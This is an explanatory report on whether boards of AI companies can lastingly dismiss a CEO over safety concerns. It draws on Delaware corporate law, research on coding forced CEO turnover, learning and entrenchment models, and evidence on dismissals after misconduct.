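# Can a Board Remove the Head of an AI Company? What Research on Forced CEO Turnover Predicts

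## What it means to force out a chief executive

A chief executive officer (CEO) runs a company day to day. A board of directors appoints, supervises and can dismiss the CEO. Some companies that develop AI have boards, or trusts that choose board members, with a duty to put safety above profit. Dismissing the CEO is the strongest power such a body has. If its members come to fear that the CEO is taking unsafe risks with AI, can they dismiss the CEO and make the dismissal last?

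Very little direct evidence exists on removing the heads of AI companies. The best-known attempt, OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023, lasted less than a week. But boards of ordinary companies push out CEOs every year, and economists and management scholars have studied thousands of these exits. Forced turnover is their term for a CEO's departure that the board or the owners imposed, whether the company announced a dismissal or a resignation. A safety-motivated removal is a forced turnover in which directors dismiss a CEO because they think the CEO's conduct makes the company's AI dangerous or keeps them from overseeing its safety. A removal is lasting if the CEO does not return to the post within a year. A reinstatement is a reversal of the decision that returns the CEO to the post within weeks or months.

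### Who can dismiss a CEO

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* gives the board the power to manage the company or direct those who do. Officers such as the CEO hold their posts on terms set by the board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules), and bylaws commonly leave dismissal to the board. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a dispute in which the bylaws let the directors remove any officer at any meeting, with or without cause, so they did not have to prove misconduct or any other grounds.

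The formal requirements for dismissing a chief executive are easy to meet. Unless the company has set a higher threshold, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of nine, five votes are always enough, and three are enough if only five directors attend. Directors can also act without a meeting, but only if all of them consent. A CEO who sits on the board is unlikely to consent, so a contested dismissal needs a meeting.

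Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. In 2015 a majority shareholder named Gorman tried to. Such a shareholder would normally elect friendly directors and have them remove the CEO, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explained in *Gorman v. Salamone*, but a voting agreement kept Gorman from electing a majority of the board. So Gorman adopted a bylaw that let shareholders dismiss officers directly, and used it. Delaware's Court of Chancery held the bylaw invalid, according to a note by the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, also titled *Gorman v. Salamone*.

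Shareholders still have the final say because they elect the directors. The holders of a majority of the votes can usually also remove directors in mid-term, so a large shareholder who dislikes a dismissal can replace the people who voted for it. Eldon Klaassen was CEO of Allegro Development and held nearly all of its common stock. After the board dismissed him, he signed a document removing two directors and filling three seats, then sued for a ruling that he was still CEO, according to the judge, Laster (2013), in *Klaassen v. Allegro*. Only shareholders can remove a director, according to Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation*, so a dismissed CEO who is also a director can still vote at board meetings.

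The board's power over the CEO is therefore only as secure as the directors' own seats, and companies fill those seats differently. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee and has no material business tie to the company. Control shares are a class of stock with extra votes, usually held by founders, and a founder with enough of them can elect the board that is supposed to judge the founder. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. This requirement changes what directors weigh when they vote but does not by itself change who elects them.

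A mission board is a group of directors or trustees who can override investors for the sake of a stated public purpose. Delaware law allows one because a company's charter (the founding document it files with the state) can give a special class of stock the right to elect some of the directors. Only the holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. If a trust holds the special stock, ordinary shareholders therefore cannot remove the trust's directors without cause. However, the charter may also contain an investor override, or kill switch, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders end the mission board's powers.

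### How researchers tell a firing from a resignation

Companies seldom admit to firing a CEO. US securities rules require a listed company to report a CEO's exit within four business days but not to give a reason, as the research firm exechange points out in *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025). In August 2024 Starbucks announced that its CEO, Laxman Narasimhan, was "stepping down", but a filing the next day described a termination by the company without cause. Few cases are this clear, because outsiders do not hear the boardroom discussion and public statements are mostly boilerplate, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance explained in *Retired or Fired* (2017). Researchers therefore have to infer whether a CEO was forced out.

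Most researchers use some version of the rules that the finance scholar Robert Parrino published in 1997, which exechange's *Academic research* sets out. A departure counts as forced if the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company fired the CEO or forced the CEO out, or that the CEO left over unspecified policy differences. Otherwise, it counts as voluntary if the CEO was 60 or older. If the CEO was younger, it counts as forced when the announcement doesn't give a reason such as death, poor health or another post, or when it gives retirement as the reason but came less than six months before the departure. Some researchers also look at what the CEO did next. Under exechange's *Simplified Push-out Algorithm*, a comparable or better job within three months points to a voluntary exit, and a worse one to a forced exit.

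In a hypothetical case, the directors of a software company lose confidence in their 54-year-old CEO and tell her that she can resign or be dismissed. The company announces that she is stepping down immediately to work on personal projects, and the *Journal* repeats the announcement. No newspaper reports a firing, but Parrino's rules correctly classify her exit as forced because she is under 60 and the announcement mentions no illness or new job. If she were 61, the same rules would classify her exit as voluntary. They would also classify a 54-year-old's exit as forced if he really had quit to sail around the world. A researcher with a few hundred such cases would conclude that CEOs become almost impossible to fire at 60, but that finding would be a result of the coding rule.

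Parrino's rules appear to count some forced departures as voluntary. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, applied them to companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US listed firms. Departures classed as voluntary ran at 6.8% a year among the companies with the best stock returns and 13.7% among those with the worst, which is odd if these CEOs were simply retiring. Forced turnover fell from 4.6% a year in a CEO's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on. Earlier scholars had read such declines as entrenchment, meaning that CEOs grow harder to remove, but misclassified departures may explain part of the decline. Founders were also less likely to be classed as forced out, yet Jenter and Lewellen found no sign that they were less likely to leave after bad results. The rules may miss some forced departures of founders because founders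 are often older and companies rarely fire them openly.

Jenter and Lewellen's answer was to stop sorting exits one by one. They estimated performance-induced turnover: departures that would not have happened had results been good, whatever the announcement said. Write P for the yearly chance that a CEO leaves at a given level of performance, and P₀ for the chance in the best-performing tenth of companies, where they assume that no one leaves because of poor results. The performance-induced rate is then

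(P − P₀) / (1 − P₀).

In the worst-performing tenth of companies, 18.7% of chief executives left each year (P), compared with the 7.7% expected if performance had been good (P₀). These rates imply performance-induced turnover of about 12% a year. Across all companies, 38% to 55% of departures were performance-induced, depending on the method, which is about twice the share that earlier studies had coded as forced.

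This measure has a serious limitation for AI companies. If a board dismisses the CEO of a booming company over safety, the measure counts the departure in P₀, along with deaths and ordinary retirements.

Reading every case by hand helps to identify forced departures, but only up to a point. Gentry, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*, had coders read news reports and company filings on 4,141 departures. They compared their classifications with three datasets from published research and found that the datasets disagreed with one another on 10% to 25% of cases. Ray Irani, for example, was 75 when he stepped down as chief executive of Occidental Petroleum, and he stayed on as chairman. One dataset classified his exit as routine, but large investors had been calling for change, and Gentry and colleagues consider it a negotiated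 ouster. Their own scheme has eight categories but none for safety, so a safety-motivated removal would have to go under job performance or "personal issues", a category that also includes cheating on expenses.

Scoring departures on a scale can show how uncertain it is whether a chief executive was forced out, but it doesn't settle the question. Stanford researchers looked at 1,399 departures that exechange had scored from 0 (almost certainly voluntary) to 10 (openly forced). As Board Agenda reported in *Most CEO resignations may be terminations* (2022), 29% scored 8 or more, 23% scored 2 or less, and the other 48% were in between.

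### How often it happens

The yearly rate of forced turnover is much higher under broader definitions and in wider indexes. Using a strict definition, the consultancy PwC's *CEO succession planning* found that 56 CEOs of S&P 500 companies resigned in 2022, only four of them under pressure. The Conference Board, a business research group, recorded no dismissals in that index in 2021, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2022). The rates below for Gentry and colleagues and for exechange are approximate, calculated by dividing their counts by 1,500 and 3,000 companies respectively.

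| Source | Companies and years | Test for a forced exit | Forced exits per 100 companies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenter and Lewellen | S&P 1500, 1993–2010 | Parrino's rules | 2.8 |
| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500, 2000–2018 | Coders' reading of news and filings | 3.6 |
| exechange | Russell 3000, 2024 | Score of 8 or more out of 10 | 4.5 |
| PwC | S&P 500, 2022 | Resigned under pressure | 0.8 |
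| Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance | S&P 500, 2021 | Dismissed | 0 |

A fair estimate for listed companies in general is three to five forced exits per 100 companies a year, or one per company every 20 to 35 years. The very largest companies may well see fewer. The rate also varies a lot from year to year. Exechange counted 48 forced exits in 2017 and 134 in 2024, and in 2025 it classed 39.8% of departures as forced, just below the 2024 record of 41.6%. But a weak share price is one of the nine signs that raise exechange's score, so a bad year on the stock market could make exits look more forced than they were.

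CEO departures of all kinds are several times as common as forced ones. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) lists 168 new CEOs in 2025, about 11 per 100 companies and the most since 2010. All these figures are for listed companies. Private companies do not have to file notices of CEO departures, and nobody has a comparable count for them.

### Votes, a reason and the ability to hold out

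To remove a CEO over safety concerns, a board needs the votes the law requires, a reason that directors will act on, and the ability to hold out when the CEO, the staff or the investors push back. A board can have the votes but not dare to use them, or it can remove the CEO and then give in to the pressure.

Company charters and the law establish who has the votes to remove a CEO, but not whether those people would use them. To study that, researchers compare companies, asking for example whether boards with more independent directors dismiss CEOs more readily, or whether founders with control shares are less likely to be forced out. But companies choose their boards and founders choose their share structures, so a difference in dismissals may come from whatever led to those choices.

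Economic theory can identify when a board that cares about the company's value should fire its CEO, given assumptions about what the directors know and what they stand to lose from a dismissal. Statistical records show why boards have actually fired CEOs. The standard measure, turnover-performance sensitivity, is how much the chance that a CEO leaves rises as the company's results worsen. Dismissals for anything other than results are a minority. Of the 1,023 dismissals that Gentry and colleagues identified, 153 were for personal issues, and in a year when the #MeToo movement pushed the rate of firings to a 15-year high, Fortune (2019) reported that five of 18 involved personal conduct. These records can show that boards sometimes act for reasons other than money, but they contain almost no evidence on whether directors would act on a technical judgment about AI risk when the company is growing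 and there is no public scandal.

The ability to hold out is the hardest to study with large datasets. Jenter and Lewellen, for instance, start with a database of executives and record a turnover when the named CEO changes. If a board dismisses a CEO and rehires the same person within days, such a database may well show no change, so failed removals tend to be missing from the statistics. Stock-price studies help a little by measuring the abnormal return, the change in a share price beyond what the market's movement that day would explain. This indicates whether investors welcomed the news, but not whether the dismissal made anyone safer. Only case histories show what happens inside a company in the days after a dismissal. They are detailed but few, and tend to cover famous companies and spectacular fights.

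Nobody has run a controlled experiment on any of this. It would mean dismissing CEOs by lot.

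## Theories of when a board fires its chief executive

Economists have no experiments to rely on, so they begin by modeling how a sensible board would behave. The directors hire a CEO without knowing how good that person is, watch the results, revise their opinion, and replace the CEO once a successor looks better by enough to justify the change. Economists call this a learning model, and most theoretical work on forced turnover builds on it.

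### The learning model

Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out a simple version. "Ability" here means the profit the company can expect under this CEO, so it covers the fit between person and company as well as talent. Directors start with an estimate a₀. After t years of results that average s, their estimate becomes

aₜ = (τ₀a₀ + tηs) / (τ₀ + tη).

Here τ₀ is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the directors' starting belief, which is high when they are sure of their choice. The precision of a single year's result is η, which is low when luck plays a large part. The new estimate is a weighted average of the starting belief and the chief executive's record, and the record gains weight each year.

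Now measure ability against the average candidate, so that an unknown successor has an expected ability of zero. If replacing the CEO costs the company r, directors who care only about its value dismiss when

aₜ ≤ −r.

A below-average CEO therefore keeps the job unless the shortfall is at least as large as the cost of the change.

These numbers are illustrative. Ability is measured in millions of dollars of yearly profit above or below what an average candidate would earn. The directors' initial estimate of the CEO's ability is zero, with a standard deviation of 40, and the effect of luck on each year's profit has a standard deviation of 80. That makes η a quarter of τ₀, and the formula simplifies to aₜ = ts / (4 + t). Replacing the CEO costs $125 million, or $25 million a year over the five years a successor might serve, so r = 25.

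Suppose the results are −60 every year. The directors' estimate is −12 after one year, −20 after two and about −26 after three, when they dismiss the CEO. They were not negligent in the first two years, because they could not yet tell a bad CEO from bad luck. If luck mattered twice as much (a standard deviation of 160), the directors would not dismiss the CEO until the twelfth year of the same results.

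Real boards seem to learn slowly about their CEOs. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, fitted a more elaborate learning model to North American listed companies and estimated that about 40% of a board's initial uncertainty about its CEO remains after 15 years.

### The cost that directors feel

Firings are too rare for slow learning alone to explain. In *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, the finance scholar Lucian Taylor (2010) used the firing rate to estimate how costly boards think it is to replace a CEO. Taylor took CEO departures between 1970 and 2006 from *Forbes* magazine's annual lists of CEO pay and used *Wall Street Journal* reports to identify the firings. Boards fired about 2% of CEOs a year. Taylor's model matches that rate only if the average board acts as if replacing the CEO costs shareholders at least $200 million.

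In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, Taylor put the average cost that directors perceive in firing a CEO at about $1.3 billion. About $300 million of that is a real cost to the company, including severance, search fees and the upheaval when a new leader replaces other managers. The remaining $1 billion is entrenchment, a cost that only directors feel. It may reflect the stress of a dismissal and the loss of a business ally or golfing friend, or directors may care less about shareholder value than about keeping a CEO they are comfortable with.

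If k stands for this private cost, the dismissal rule becomes

aₜ ≤ −(r + k).

With Taylor's ratio, k in the example would be about 83, and the threshold would move from −25 to −108. The directors would then never dismiss a CEO who loses 60 a year, because their estimate cannot fall below −60. Taylor's own model implies that without entrenchment, boards would fire 13% of CEOs a year and shareholder value would rise by 3%.

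The $1 billion is a residual, however, because Taylor did not observe directors' feelings, and k includes anything that holds boards back and is missing from the model. In the larger half of the S&P 500 the estimate was close to zero, perhaps because directors of very big companies have public reputations to protect. Entrenchment is also not necessarily a mistake. Taylor points out that shareholders may accept a friendly board to attract a talented CEO, and the model covers only what happens after that choice. Lyman, using data from 1995 to 2019, also concluded that boards fire too seldom, and found that the effective cost of replacing a CEO was only about 15% higher at less independent boards.

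### Boards forget old results

The updating formula makes two testable predictions. Directors should weigh every year's result equally, so a bad result from a decade ago matters as much as one from last year. They should also react less to each new result as the record grows. In the example, a new result has a weight of one fifth in the first year and one fourteenth in the tenth.

Jenter and Lewellen tested both predictions by estimating separately how each recent year's stock return affected the chance of a performance-induced departure, and neither prediction held. A return from three years back had about a third as much effect as the previous year's, and returns from four or more years back had almost none. Boards reacted about as strongly to new results in a CEO's tenth year as in the second. The pattern was similar when they used only departures that Parrino's rules classify as forced.

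The learning model can still fit the data if ability, or the CEO's fit with the company, changes over time. Let v be the variance of the directors' belief about ability at the end of last year and w the variance of the change in ability since then. In Jenter and Lewellen's extended model, last year's result has v / (v + w) times the weight of this year's. If the change doubles the variance of the directors' belief (w = v), last year's result counts half as much. To fit the data, the changes must be large enough to cancel most of what directors learn each year, which seems unlikely for a trait like ability. Boards may instead punish recent failure so that CEOs keep working hard, or some CEOs may give up after a bad spell. Jenter and Lewellen do not rule out either explanation.

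These results also weaken Taylor's estimate, which assumes that a CEO's ability is constant and relies on press reports to identify firings. If that method misses many forced exits, boards are less reluctant to fire than Taylor's 2% suggests, and k is smaller. The findings imply that the head of an AI company gets a great deal of protection from a current boom and little from a distinguished record five years ago.

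### Success buys a friendlier board

So far k has been a fixed number. In Hermalin and Weisbach's *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998), the CEO can influence how closely directors watch. The CEO's bargaining power comes from looking better than any likely successor.

In the model, directors see the company's first results and dismiss a CEO who seems bad at the job. Otherwise, they and the CEO bargain over pay and who will fill the empty board seats. The new board then decides how much effort to put into monitoring, which means seeking private information about the CEO. If it gets that information and the news is bad enough, it dismisses the CEO.

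Directors may agree to friendlier colleagues because, if they already monitor as much as they think worthwhile, they lose almost nothing by monitoring slightly less. Every extra dollar of pay, by contrast, costs the company a full dollar. The CEO enjoys holding the job and gains a good deal from lighter monitoring. So a CEO who is only somewhat better than the alternatives can get a friendly board more easily than a raise, and a much better one can get both.

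Success also weakens oversight in a second way, even if the board's membership stays the same. When directors already think highly of the CEO, new information is unlikely to change their decision, so they have less reason to look for it. Hermalin and Weisbach's model predicts that boards become less independent after strong results and over a CEO's tenure, and they report that patterns of director turnover fit this prediction. Research on co-opted directors, who joined after the CEO took office, tests the idea more directly.

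### Directors who keep their doubts to themselves

A board can also keep a CEO whom most of its members privately want to remove. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a board of two directors in which the CEO can eject a hostile member. Directors in this model become reluctant to oppose management and often vote unanimously in its favour, according to the summary in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012). A unanimous vote of confidence is therefore weak evidence that the directors privately support the CEO.

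Most CEOs lack the votes to remove a director, but many influence whom the company nominates at the next election. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extended the idea to boards of any size. In their model, each director forms a private impression of the CEO, the directors talk, and then they vote. If the CEO survives, directors who spoke against the CEO may be penalized.

Take a director who has doubts. Let m be the chance that a majority shares them, g the improvement that a successor would bring in the odds of having a good CEO, q the director's own loss if the company ends up with a bad one, and d the expected penalty for speaking up in vain. The director speaks if

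m × g × q ≥ (1 − m) × d.

Suppose a board has nine directors, half of all CEO candidates are good, and each director's impression of the CEO is right 70% of the time. A director who doubts the CEO then sees about a 72% chance that a majority of the board shares the doubt, and expects a replacement to be 20 percentage points more likely to be good. The director speaks up only if the loss from dissenting without a majority is less than about half the benefit of having a good CEO instead of a bad one. If the loss is larger, every doubting director stays silent, and the CEO keeps the job even if all nine have doubts.

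Directors who privately doubt the CEO are more likely to stay silent when the published results are excellent, because they expect their colleagues to back the CEO, which lowers m. If m fell to 30% and nothing else changed, d would have to be less than a tenth of q. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu found that in a version of their model with two rounds of voting, directors may wait until the damage is public because they can't count on one another's votes before then.

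### The same decision when the worry is safety

Suppose the CEO runs an AI company and has beaten the average candidate by 60 a year for six years. The directors' estimate is +36. A senior researcher privately tells some of them that the CEO is cutting safety tests short. Profits are rising and nothing has gone wrong yet, but if something does, most of the people harmed will be outside the company.

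The rule needs two more terms. Let H be the yearly harm to outsiders that directors expect under this CEO beyond what they would expect under a successor. Let λ (lambda) be the weight they give to a dollar of that harm compared with a dollar of profit. They dismiss when

λH ≥ aₜ + r + k.

To illustrate H, suppose that directors initially saw a 10% chance that anyone in this job would run the company dangerously. They would receive such a warning in 60% of dangerous cases and, as a false alarm, in 20% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the warning raises the 10% to 25%. If a dangerous CEO adds a 4% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident, the expected harm is $500 million a year under this CEO and $200 million under an unknown successor, who has a 10% chance of being dangerous. H is the difference, $300 million.

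| The directors' position | aₜ + r + k ($ million a year) | Smallest λ that leads to dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Poor results (aₜ = −20), no private cost | 5 | 0.02 |
| Strong results (aₜ = +36), no private cost | 61 | 0.20 |
| Strong results, private cost at Taylor's ratio | 144 | 0.48 |

After poor results, almost any concern for outsiders is enough for directors to fire the CEO. After strong results, they do so only if they weigh outsiders' losses at least a fifth as heavily as the company's own, or nearly half as heavily if dismissing the CEO is also painful for them personally. If they give outsiders' losses no weight (λ = 0), they keep the CEO however credible the warning. A serious accident would also hurt the company, and aₜ includes that harm. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so aₜ captures little of the harm from the worst outcomes.

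The other terms probably also make dismissal less likely. Replacing the leader of a fast-growing company may cost more than replacing the leader of a failing one, which raises r. Years of success will have made the board friendlier, which raises k. They will also have made directors less inclined to look for private information, which is their only source of warning. The CEO controls much of the other information they receive, and Adams and Ferreira (2005) show in another model that a CEO may withhold information from an independent board because it is a tougher monitor.

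Time doesn't help much either. Directors learn more about the CEO's skill as a manager from each year of profit figures, but a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a 4% yearly risk. If they wait for public evidence, as in the two-round voting model, they may not get it until the accident happens.

Boards judge CEOs on more than profits. Taylor's model includes an "additional signal", which covers things like market share, new projects and how the CEO spends time, and Knowledge at Wharton reports Taylor's view that boards are right to use it. A safety warning could be part of that signal, which is some reason for optimism. The closest evidence is less encouraging. Jenter and Lewellen studied CEOs whose companies had been through accounting scandals, shareholder lawsuits or similar misconduct, and found that departures rose sharply when results were weak but did not rise significantly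 when results were very strong. Directors might take a threat to life more seriously than these financial offences.

Giving directors shares, a standard remedy for their silence, could backfire. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, directors who own more shares speak up sooner because they lose more money under a bad CEO. But when the fear is that a profitable CEO is dangerous, those shares give directors a reason to stay quiet. A director without shares doesn't have that conflict, but would need a non-financial reason to speak up, such as a legal duty to the public or a reputation for taking safety seriously.

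## What statistical records show about the causes of dismissal

Records of several thousand CEO departures since 1990 show how closely boards' decisions match the learning model and how often boards dismiss CEOs for reasons other than poor results.

### Poor results come first

CEOs are more likely to leave when their company's shares do badly, and this is one of the most solid findings in the field. *Robust Models of CEO Turnover* (Fee, Hadlock and colleagues, 2015) tested it with data on nearly every CEO departure at US listed companies from 1990 onwards, varying the years, the definition of a forced exit, the statistical method and the measure of performance. In every version, CEOs whose company's shares had lagged the industry were significantly more likely to leave, as the same researchers explained in *Luck and CEO Turnover* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015).

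Jenter and Lewellen's higher estimate, that poor results cause 55% of departures, comes from a model that gives each CEO two separate yearly chances of leaving, one that shrinks as results improve and one unrelated to results. In that model, 13.3% of CEOs near the bottom of the performance ranking (the 5th percentile) lose their jobs because of results each year, compared with 2.1% near the top (the 95th). Among CEOs in their first eight years, results account for about 65% of departures.

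### Industry slumps and booms

If every chipmaker's shares fall by a third because demand has collapsed, directors can learn little from the fall about any one chipmaker's CEO. Sensible directors would judge their CEO by how the company performed compared with its rivals.

Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found that boards only partly discount industry-wide performance when deciding whether to dismiss a CEO. They collected 3,365 CEO departures at 3,042 companies between 1993 and 2009, and classed 875 as forced and 2,490 as voluntary. They split each company's stock return into the part predicted by its industry's return, which they treated as luck, and the rest, which they treated as the company's own performance. They then measured how each part affected the chance of a dismissal. When the industry part fell from the 90th percentile to the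 10th, the chance of a forced exit doubled.

One set of estimates in their *Internet Appendix* (2014) implies that a stock-market loss of x in the previous year multiplies the risk of dismissal by

- e^(2.53x) if the loss is the company's own
- e^(1.57x) if the loss comes from the industry.

For a loss of 30% (x = 0.3), the risk of dismissal is 2.1 times its usual level in the first case and 1.6 times in the second. So boards allow for some bad luck, but not enough.

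Many CEOs whose companies lagged their rivals kept their jobs when the industry was doing well but would have lost them in a downturn. How the industry was doing made little difference to CEOs whose companies were beating their rivals.

Boards might have good reasons to dismiss more CEOs in industry downturns. Jenter and Kanaan found the effect even at companies worth less than 1% of their industry, so it can't be explained only by CEOs of dominant companies helping to cause the downturn. The effect also wasn't largest for new CEOs, whom directors know least well, as it should have been if boards were acting on what downturns taught them about a CEO. Downturns may call for different skills, which these tests don't rule out, or directors may be mistaking luck for ability.

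Fee and colleagues dispute the finding itself. Parrino's rules rely on press accounts, and Fee and colleagues suspect that reporters are quicker to call an exit a firing when absolute or relative results are poor. A few extreme stock returns can also dominate the estimates. They tried broader definitions of turnover and replaced raw returns with percentile ranks to give extreme years less weight. The industry effect held only under a very specific combination of choices. They conclude that boards judge CEOs against their industry and rarely, if ever, punish them for bad luck.

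Press bias can't easily explain the whole effect, though. If reporters relabelled ordinary exits as firings during slumps, voluntary exits would fall as forced exits rose. In Jenter and Kanaan's appendix, voluntary exits hardly changed with industry returns in the previous year. The objection about extreme returns still stands, so the effect of luck may be real but smaller than a doubling.

This dispute matters less for a leading AI company than for one that is falling behind. Both sides would expect the CEO of a company that outperforms its rivals to be fairly safe from dismissal. If Jenter and Kanaan are right, an AI boom also protects the CEO of a company that trails its rivals, and an AI slump endangers that CEO even if the company's safety practices haven't changed.

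### Technology CEOs during the AI boom

Recent figures offer some support for the idea that a boom protects CEOs. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* (2026), by the executive search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, counted a record 234 CEO departures in 2025 across the world's leading stock indices. But departures in the technology sector halved, from 40 in 2024 to 20 in 2025. Nick Fletcher, who leads the firm's technology practice in Australia, explained that many boards were reluctant to change CEOs while capital was flooding in and the pace of change was already high.

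Spencer Stuart's figures show the opposite trend. Technology, media and telecommunications companies in the S&P 1500 appointed 33 new CEOs in 2025, up from 18 the year before and the highest number in over ten years. Both counts can be right because they cover different companies. Spencer Stuart's includes media and telecoms companies and many small firms, and small firms had the strongest rise in turnover that year. Russell Reynolds Associates follows large companies worldwide. Neither count separates AI companies from the rest of the sector or dismissals from retirements, so the fall from 40 to 20 in the Russell Reynolds count is weak evidence at best.

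Turnover then dropped more widely. O'Kelley and Combe (2026), in *Global CEO Turnover Index*, counted 101 departures in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total in nine years of records. Departures in the S&P 500 fell from 36 to 30. They suggest that rising stock markets may have reduced the pressure for change. Activist investors, who buy shares to press for changes at a company, remained active, but only 3% of their campaigns demanded new management.

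The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) offers an apparent counterexample, but many of those departures were probably not dismissals. Brian Campbell of The Conference Board told Business Chief, in *Why are CEO Departures Rising at Successful Companies?* (2025), that boards were bringing forward successions they had already planned. According to the website StrongYes, 40% of technology CEOs who left in 2025 did so under a succession plan, compared with 5% in 2023, and board-led removals fell to 9% of exits across all industries. Replacing a CEO early and on friendly terms, as a board may well do when it likes its results, is very different from removing one who wants to stay.

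### Dismissals for other reasons

Roughly one in six forced exits does not follow poor results. Jenter and Lewellen found that 82% of the exits that Parrino's rules class as forced were more likely than not due to performance, leaving 18%. In Jenter and Kanaan's appendix, 132 of 791 forced exits (17%) were at companies whose shares had done better over the previous year than the industry's return would predict. Gentry and colleagues' coders attributed 15% of dismissals to personal issues. The three figures measure different things, so their agreement may be partly coincidental, but none suggests that such dismissals are common.

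Gentry and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. Their 4,141 departures between 2000 and 2018 divide as follows.

| Coded reason | Departures | Share of all departures |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement | 2,193 | 53% |
| Dismissal for job performance | 870 | 21% |
| Other (mergers, interim CEOs and similar) | 649 | 16% |
| Dismissal for personal issues | 153 | 4% |
| New opportunity | 117 | 3% |
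| Illness | 69 | 2% |
| Death | 48 | 1% |
| No information found | 42 | 1% |

Dismissals for personal issues, which include behavioral and policy-related problems, averaged eight a year among about 1,500 companies, and ranged from two in 2012 to 15 in 2006. These CEOs almost always left immediately, and the announcement usually cited a specific violation, such as a breach of the company's personnel rules. Police had arrested one CEO a few days earlier. Another was accused of backdating stock options, which means pretending the company granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower.

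Some safety disputes may be hidden in the larger category, job performance. It includes "leadership deficiencies", and a board that had lost confidence in a CEO's handling of risk could describe the problem that way. Gentry and colleagues also treated an exit as voluntary unless they found enough evidence that it was forced. They published a short narrative and links to sources for each departure, so another researcher could recheck the cases for safety disputes. The database has since grown to cover 1992 to 2023, according to *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2023* (2021).

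Directors give a different picture of why CEOs leave than newspapers do. For its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors asked 150 respondents why their company's last CEO had left, allowing more than one reason. Planned retirement was the most common, at 44%. Respondents also cited poor execution of the strategy (19%), disappointing financial results (14%), strategic disagreement between the board and the CEO (12%), and a breakdown in their relationship (10%). Only five respondents (3%) mentioned ethical concerns.

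Open conflict with the board therefore seems to be a fairly ordinary reason for a CEO to leave, about as common as bad financial results. But the survey doesn't separate dismissals from resignations, and directors may be more willing to recall a disagreement about strategy than a failure they should have noticed. Poor results can also cause a CEO's relationship with the board to break down.

Misconduct may be becoming a more common cause. *CEO exits due to misconduct have doubled compared to 2024* (Ewen, 2026) quotes Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, who sees such cases as questions of judgment and no longer only of romance or morality. This broader standard could cover a reckless attitude to safety. Still, if Gentry and colleagues' average doubled, it would be only about one company in a hundred each year.

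Founders seem especially hard to remove for reasons other than results. Jenter and Lewellen estimated that 3.4% of founder-CEOs a year left for reasons unrelated to performance, compared with 6.3% of other CEOs. They suggest that either founders rarely choose to retire when things are going well, or boards struggle to force them out over anything except a bad stock price. If the second explanation is right, a board may struggle to remove the successful founder of an AI company.

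### Misconduct, misstated accounts and candor

Financial misconduct is the closest well-documented parallel to a safety failure, because the CEO has done something wrong that profits alone would not reveal. Jenter and Lewellen studied 412 CEOs who were in office when a period of misconduct ended. The misconduct included accounting irregularities, backdated options, conduct that led to shareholder class-action lawsuits, and misrepresentation that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US markets regulator) or the Department of Justice.

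In the five years after misconduct, 21% of CEOs left each year, compared with 12% in other years. The rate was 26% after class actions and 16% after backdating scandals. Under Parrino's rules, 49% of the departures after misconduct count as forced, compared with 22% of other departures.

These CEOs also tended to have poor results, which could have led boards to dismiss them anyway. Jenter and Lewellen therefore estimated the effect of misconduct at a given level of performance. Misconduct raised the yearly chance of a performance-induced departure from 6.2% to 16.5% in the year it ended and the year after. Directors seem to have thought less of the CEO because of the misconduct, or to have become less patient with poor results. They did not become significantly more likely to part with CEOs who had very strong results.

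Shareholder pressure, like scandal, can lead to the dismissal of a CEO who is already vulnerable, but on average it has not been enough to remove one whose company is doing very well. An activist campaign raised the chance of a performance-induced departure from 6.3% to 11.9% a year, and a large sell-off by institutional investors raised it to 10.1%. Neither significantly raised departures at companies with very strong results.

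CEOs seem more likely to lose their jobs for dishonesty than for error. Jenter and Lewellen cite several earlier studies in which CEO turnover rose after companies corrected their accounts, especially if the misstatements had been intentional. They also cite Karpoff and coauthors, who found that the vast majority of managers whom US authorities identified as culpable for financial misrepresentation lost their jobs. Both findings concern cases in which someone had established what the manager did.

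This suggests that directors who fear for safety would find it easier to dismiss a CEO for a documented lie than for a forecast of danger. Suppose a CEO tells the board the company has completed its safety tests, but internal emails show it skipped half of them. Directors can check this without agreeing on how dangerous the AI is. A director with doubts can also expect colleagues to share them, which makes speaking up less risky. If the only complaint is that the CEO's plans create a 4% yearly risk of disaster, the directors have to trust a disputed estimate, and the CEO can find a respectable expert who puts the risk near zero.

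None of these datasets separately counts lies to directors, so the comparison is an inference from related offenses. The evidence of dishonesty also has to be good enough to show to other people. In 2023, OpenAI's board said Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid", but the accusation did not keep him out of the job.

### Before the harm or after it

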